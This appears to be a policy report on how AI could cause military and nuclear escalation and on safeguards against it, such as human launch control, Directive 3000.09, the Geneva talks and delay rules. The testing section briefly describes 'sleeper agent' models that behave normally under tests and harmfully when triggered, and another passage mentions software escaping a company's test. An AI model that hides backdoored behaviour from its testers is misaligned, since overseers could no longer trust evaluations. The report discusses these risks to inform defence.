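Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was the closest the Soviet Union came to building an automated launch system. It was meant to let Soviet leaders wait out a doubtful warning. It entered service in 1985, and by most accounts it stayed off until leaders switched it on in a crisis. Its sensors monitored shock waves, pressure and radiation. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, the system shut down after a suspected explosion if its links to the General Staff still worked and no further signs of attack appeared for between 15 minutes and an hour. The officer on duty in a protected bunker received the authority to launch only if those links had failed. Command rockets could then fly across the country and broadcast launch orders to the remaining missiles.

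Accounts differ on how much of this was automatic. In 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, described a system that would launch everything by itself if the leadership died. Another general, Andrian Danilevich, said the same year that the Soviet Union had considered an automatic trigger but rejected it as too dangerous. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a rocket research institute, also said the military had rejected the design, on Korobushin's own advice. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party adviser on arms, said the system worked but was not completely automatic.

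These men may have been describing two designs, a fully automatic one that was never built and a partly automatic one that the Soviet Union built. Podvig and most recent accounts say that a person had to make the final decision. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation mentions one man with a launch button, while another account describes three officers on duty. RAND calls Perimeter an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, which would also fit a system where a junior officer presses the button. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still worked.

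The Soviet Perimeter system is a poor example of using automation to commit to a threat. Moscow kept it secret during the Cold War, so it could not make a Soviet threat more believable to Washington, and its final step apparently handed control to a person.

Dead Hand also had several safeguards against a false launch. Someone would have to have switched the system on, the sensors would have to report an explosion that had not happened, the communication links would have to fail, and the officer would have to go ahead. These safeguards work well only if the failures are independent. A heavy conventional attack on command bunkers could shake the ground and cut the links at the same time, though it should not raise radiation levels. RAND lists a false indication from Dead Hand as one of three main paths to an inadvertent nuclear conflict.

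In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, made a public threat by alluding to Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, in an online quarrel with President Trump. On 1 August Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. This was more an exchange of insults than a crisis, but the threat drew a counter-threat and no concession.

### Software that looks for a way out

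Software could also help people find and understand offers of restraint, but the clearest test so far was discouraging. In June 2025, the Institute for Integrated Transitions (IFIT), which works on peace negotiations, asked six language models for advice on real conflicts in Syria, Sudan and Mexico. Two teams of five researchers scored each answer on ten criteria, such as whether it warned of risks or did the basic checks expected of a mediator. The models averaged 27 out of 100, and the best, Google's Gemini, scored 38.

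IFIT describes the advice as dangerous, but it wrote the scoring criteria itself and did not report how human mediators would have scored on the same prompts. The models also answered only a single message, and developers have since replaced them. IFIT thinks better standing instructions could correct many of the faults. This seems plausible given how much a request to consider de-escalation changed the small model's behavior in Elbaum and Panter's wargame.

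CSIS, the think tank behind the nuclear benchmark, has built a more specialised tool for the war in Ukraine. CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* identifies 20 items for negotiation, covering territory, security, economics and justice. Users of the simulator draft an agreement and see whether it keeps every party's satisfaction above a minimum level. According to The Living Library's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals*, the underlying model drew on 374 peace agreements and ceasefires, a questionnaire about trade-offs and data from 45 experts who played a negotiation game.

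Giving a model such material may help correct the shortage of text about calming a crisis, which Panda and Reddie blame for escalation. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* likewise stresses the choice of data and the order of the questions, and notes that 60% of wars end in some form of compromise. But the two sides may still reject terms that look acceptable to both on paper, and no published trial seems to compare negotiators who used a tool to find such terms with those who did not.

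Other uses remain proposals. After a workshop with more than 45 mediators and technology experts, Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds suggested using AI to sort information, translate, explore scenarios and monitor agreements (*AI and the Future of Mediation*). The mediators worried about confidentiality and misrepresentation, and the report recommends starting with a narrow pilot. CSIS's *AI and the Future of Conflict* recommends testing such systems for overconfidence, misread intentions and premature advice to use force before anyone relies on them in a crisis.

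Mediation takes weeks or months, so a tool for comparing interpretations would probably be more useful in a fast crisis. In the drone example, software could list the possible explanations and suggest what evidence would distinguish them, such as whether other drones in the area had also lost their way. Analysts could check those explanations against the evidence, whereas a single label such as "hostile incursion" would hide the alternatives.

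Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants software to predict how an adversary would respond. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, first published by RealClearDefense, Peters (2026) imagines a model of Chinese decision-making that includes profiles of individual leaders. For a conventional American strike on a naval base on Hainan, the model might estimate a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these estimates as one input, and people would still make the decision.

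An estimated 12% chance of nuclear war would be a strong argument for restraint if a commander could trust the estimate. But telling whether the true figure was 12% or 6% would take roughly 200 comparable crises, and no comparable crisis has ever occurred. Peters argues that it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts adversaries better than people do. AI has not met that condition for nuclear crises, and the forecasts in Payne's tournament tested only how well models predicted other models. The list of possible responses could still be useful without the percentages, because it might include one the planners had overlooked.

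## Rules and procedures meant to prevent escalation

Peters assumes that people would make the final decision on any nuclear strike, which is the safeguard governments promise most often. This safeguard, like the other measures that governments have adopted or researchers have proposed, deals with a small part of the argument about AI.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Which premises it addresses |
|---|---|---|
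| Human control of nuclear launch | States that have promised it | Automated systems reacting to each other, for nuclear weapons only |
| US Directive 3000.09 | The American armed forces | Automated systems reacting to each other |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | Automated systems reacting to each other, cheaper force |
| Hotlines and incident channels | The governments that set them up | Lost signals of restraint, short decision time |
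| An agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Nobody yet | Automated systems reacting to each other, lost signals |
| Independent confirmation, testing and stated uncertainty | Armed forces that adopt them | Hostile readings, people acting on them |
| Required delays | Armed forces that adopt them | Short decision time, automated systems reacting to each other |

### Human control of nuclear launch

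At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi committed to human control of nuclear use. The commitment is political, with no legal force and no inspections, and each government published its own account of it. If both sides keep it, neither will let a machine answer a warning with a nuclear strike, and neither will make the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested.

In a 2022 working paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the promise to the assessment that leaders receive. But the promise may not change much in practice, because an officer who reads the software's conclusion aloud to the president is arguably a human involved in informing the decision.

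In June 2025, SIPRI counted just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states as having made such a promise, based on that working paper, China's account of the Lima meeting and a blueprint from a 2024 summit on military AI. The working paper and the Lima meeting cover four states, so the fifth presumably comes from the blueprint. Counts made in 2026 reach seven, leaving two states that have made no such promise. The two figures are compatible because a later count can include new promises or rely on weaker evidence, such as a diplomat's speech.

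Congress declared in its defence policy act for 2025 that it is American policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The provision carries no penalty. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

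In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, which called for human control over such systems. More than 110 states voted for it, more than 40 abstained, and fewer than ten voted against, including the United States and Russia. The United States had itself endorsed human control, so its vote can't simply mean that it opposed the principle. General Assembly resolutions don't bind states, so this one mainly shows how few governments were willing to oppose it.

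The word "decision" is also open to interpretation. SIPRI reports that Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, is expected to operate autonomously once deployed. Launching it would be a human decision, but the drone might reach its target much later, after the crisis had changed.

A larger gap is that a leader can control the final decision without controlling the assessment behind it. Suppose only the president can order a launch, but the software preparing the briefing includes the first sensor's alarm and omits that the second sensor detected nothing. In the earlier example, the president would see a 72% chance of attack instead of 12%, which would exceed the 60% threshold for striking. The president would still choose freely, and no government would have broken its promise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* makes the general point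 that a human in the loop is "only meaningful if that human can actually exercise judgment".

### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The Pentagon issued its main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. It applies only to the American armed forces, and the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. The 2023 version requires "appropriate" human judgement, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Developers have to test a weapon in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts. If a weapon cannot finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request further instructions.

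These requirements should make accidental escalation less likely. They do little to address the fifth premise, because a weapon that passes every review still keeps soldiers out of danger. The directive also sets no minimum amount of human judgement, and the Pentagon can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

The directive does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, attribute this omission to the assumption that such software preserves human judgement because a person still authorises the use of force. They argue that the systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". An analyst who receives a ranked list of targets, with confidence levels and estimates of civilian harm, chooses among options the software has already selected.

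They want the Pentagon to extend the directive. The Pentagon would name one person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. People would review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting process. The Pentagon would also keep readable logs of the system's reasoning, and lawyers would review the software the same way they review weapons.

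The review requirement would be slow but feasible. With three stages instead of one, the earlier estimate for checking 1,000 targets in a day rises from about 21 people to about 63. That is more than three times the size of the targeting cell that used Maven, so commanders would have to give up some of the staff savings that made the software attractive.

The accountability rule would not cover cases like that of the Chinese ship, in which the chatbot neither generated a target nor recommended force. Labelling the software's conclusions in the intelligence report would have been more useful there.

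Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that US Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability and judgement, and to protect soldiers' skills, as the armed forces adopt AI. Neither had passed by late November. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, meanwhile, announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

### The talks in Geneva

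International rules would have to come from slower talks among governments, which discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts drafted possible elements of an agreement. Its chair told a UN meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

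The *Rolling text* (2025), the working document of the GGE on LAWS, contains a draft definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems. It covers a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. ThePrint reports that the draft also called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". In a working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) urged governments not to weaken or narrow the definition, because every other provision depends on it.

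A conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide what to do with the draft. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding measures. The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", and that the conference settled on "develop".

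The experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while campaigners quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) called it a watered-down mandate. Both have a point, since governments have moved from discussing elements of an agreement to drafting one, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons have accepted no limits.

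Supporters of a treaty could take it to another forum, such as the UN General Assembly, which can act by majority vote. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in October 163 states in an Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations. A treaty made that way might discourage many countries from buying autonomous weapons. It would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined, so it would do little about a crisis between two major powers.

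Even a binding treaty might not address much of the escalation problem, because the talks are chiefly about protecting civilians and keeping weapons within the laws of war. The Red Cross, for example, wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people directly. The ban would help where an unpredictable weapon might start a clash by accident. But in the earlier example of two navies in a strait, the uncrewed boats called in reinforcements, switched on targeting radar and jammed each other before any of them fired. A definition of autonomous weapons based on engaging a target would probably not cover those steps.

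### Hotlines and the new AI channel

Rivals can also agree to talk when something goes wrong. A hotline delivers messages faster, so it helps with lost signals and short decision time. It is most useful in a crisis that lasts hours or days. A president with seven minutes to respond to a missile warning would hardly have time to find an interpreter, reach the other leader and judge the answer.

Crisis communication depends on the other side answering. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. A government may stay silent because it hasn't decided what to say, or because it fears that talking will look like weakness. An automated acknowledgement would at least confirm that the message had arrived, though not that anyone with authority had read it.

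On 25 September 2026 the White House announced a US-China dialogue on AI and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. Neither statement defines an incident, so the term could cover a military drone that crosses a border, a cyberattack by software that has escaped from a company's test, or both.

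The channel still seemed unfinished in November. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state media report, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying the two countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other of serious incidents. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent expected to advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, where Trump met Xi on 19 November.

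After that meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved" in military decisions made by AI. In the same interview, quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement meant that no "major military operation" should start without a person involved. The second version is much weaker, because a person could approve a naval patrol and then leave the decision to fire to the boats' AI.

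According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the understanding did not appear in any written statement, so it is impossible to tell which version Xi accepted. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must be left to humans, commanders could come to rely on machines under pressure. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war. Such scenarios would help the two governments decide what to report through the channel.

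Nuclear diplomacy made similarly limited progress that week. Trump, Xi and Putin declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but they set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

### Rules for encounters

Rules of behaviour can prevent incidents. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement after years of dangerous encounters between their ships. It barred their navies from simulating attacks on each other's ships, for example by aiming guns at them, and provided for regular meetings to discuss complaints. In a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems.

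In the example of the uncrewed boats in the strait, the two navies could agree on a minimum distance between boats, a signal that marks a boat as uncrewed, and a ban on pointing targeting radar at it. They could also agree that a boat will turn away if it loses contact with its operator. In the reaction model, such rules lower r, the size of each response relative to the previous move. If a boat still strayed, its signal and its turn away would be evidence of a fault.

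The obvious objection to all such promises is that nobody can verify them. An inspector can count missile launchers, but a navy could show its rival one version of its software and install another the next day. Disclosing the software's real settings would also help an enemy exploit them. A state that suspects cheating may keep its own weapons in automatic mode, which gives the other side a reason to do the same.

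Rules for encounters partly avoid this problem because they apply to conduct that the other side can see. A navy can tell whether a boat kept its distance without reading its code, and hundreds of ordinary encounters would build up a record. That record is weaker evidence of how the boats would behave in a crisis, when officers may switch them to different settings. After an accident, a government that claims a malfunction could hand over the drone's logs, much as the neighbour in the earlier example handed over its flight plan, although the logs might be forged or reveal how the drone works.

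Human control of nuclear launch is even harder to observe from outside. The best reply is that leaders mostly want to keep that control anyway. A state that secretly automated its launch system would itself risk an accidental war, and it could not use the system to deter anyone without revealing that it had broken its promise of human control. These drawbacks make cheating less tempting, except to a leader who expects to die in a first strike and wants to ensure retaliation.

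Chatham House expects binding global rules on escalation involving autonomous systems to be "decades away at best" and considers multilateral talks too slow to help in an emergency. It recommends drafting agreements in advance, with their main obligations settled, so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. American officials, for example, had drafted limits on a group of greenhouse gases years before other countries agreed to them in 2016. Two navies could likewise prepare rules for uncrewed boats now and sign them after a near miss, when leaders would be more willing to accept them.

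### Confirming a warning

Armed forces can adopt other safeguards without a rival's consent. A state that checks its warnings is less likely to start a war by mistake, even if its rival doesn't do the same. In June 1980, for example, the American Joint Chiefs required sensor data to confirm a computer's warning.

In the crisis from the earlier worked example, the first sensor alone missed 50 of the 5,000 attacks and gave 1,900 false alarms. If officers act only when both sensors report an attack, false alarms fall to 38, but missed attacks rise to about 298. If the sensors share software and a flaw in it makes the second repeat half of the first one's false alarms, officers get 950 false alarms instead of 38, which removes much of the benefit of the second sensor.

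When the sensors disagree, officers could still check again and take precautions that an adversary is unlikely to mistake for an attack, such as moving crews to shelter. This would catch some of the 248 extra attacks that the two-sensor rule misses. Officers would need to see each sensor's reading separately.

The display can also help by stating what the estimate depends on. For the first sensor's alarm, it would show a 72% chance of attack if the chance beforehand was 1 in 20, and 4.7% if it was 1 in 1,000. A commander could then see that most of the estimated danger came from an assumption and ask who had made it. But this requires reliable error rates for the sensor, which developers lack for crises they have never seen.

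### Testing for a bad day

FAS recommends testing how systems perform under stress, against an adversary and as people actually use them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways similarly want simulated "military ranges" that include time pressure and the danger of escalation. A useful test of warning software would add jamming and extra air traffic, remove a sensor, and measure how much the false-alarm rate rises.

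The tests should include the crews and prepare them for false alarms, which the Patriot crews' training did not do. If some alarms in an exercise were false and the crew didn't know which, the exercise would show whether officers check an alarm that is convincing but wrong. For a language model, testers would also have to vary the wording of each question and ask it more than once.

Even extensive testing leaves considerable doubt. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 successes in a row (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05). The tests must also resemble the crisis, and testers would have to repeat many of them after a major software update. An enemy could also defeat the tests by tampering with the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of "sleeper agents", models altered to behave normally in tests and harmfully when a certain trigger appears. Research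 suggests that this hidden behaviour can survive standard safety measures, including tests by people trying to provoke it.

### The price of waiting

The simplest way to protect time for checking is to require a delay. A commander might have to wait ten minutes, or until a second sensor reports, before striking a target on the rival's territory. The second-sensor rule would have made the commander in the missile-boat example wait for the drone's report. A delay would also interrupt a chain of automated responses, as the five-second halt did in the Flash Crash.

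The objection is that a defender who waits may lose ships, missiles or its leaders. The strike-threshold model can show when that loss outweighs the benefit. Suppose the chance of attack is 72%, striking first costs 60 and being struck after waiting costs 100. Striking at once therefore costs 60. If the commander checks the second sensor and strikes only if it also reports an attack, the expected loss is

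0.69 × 60 + 0.036 × 100 = 45.

Here 0.69 is the chance that the second sensor reports an attack, and 0.036 is the chance that an attack is coming but the sensor misses it. Checking reduces the loss by 15 if checking itself does no harm. If the delay increases the loss from a later strike against a real attacker, checking remains the better choice until that loss rises from 60 to about 82. If the enemy's missiles would arrive before the second reading, waiting leads to a loss of at least 72, and striking at once looks better.

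The objection to a delay rule is strong for a state whose weapons are easy to destroy and that would have little warning of an attack, but much weaker for one with submarines at sea. The best reply is to make waiting safer by hiding or protecting the forces that would retaliate. A delay rule can also exempt purely defensive fire. Interceptors could shoot at incoming missiles immediately, while any strike on the launchers waited for a person's approval. An automated defence would then give commanders more time, provided it identified the missiles correctly and did not hit an airliner or a friendly aircraft.

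An enemy that knows about a fixed delay can also plan an attack to finish before it ends. Keeping the delay's length secret would make that harder, but then the delay cannot reassure a nervous rival, which will probably prepare for the fastest response it thinks possible.
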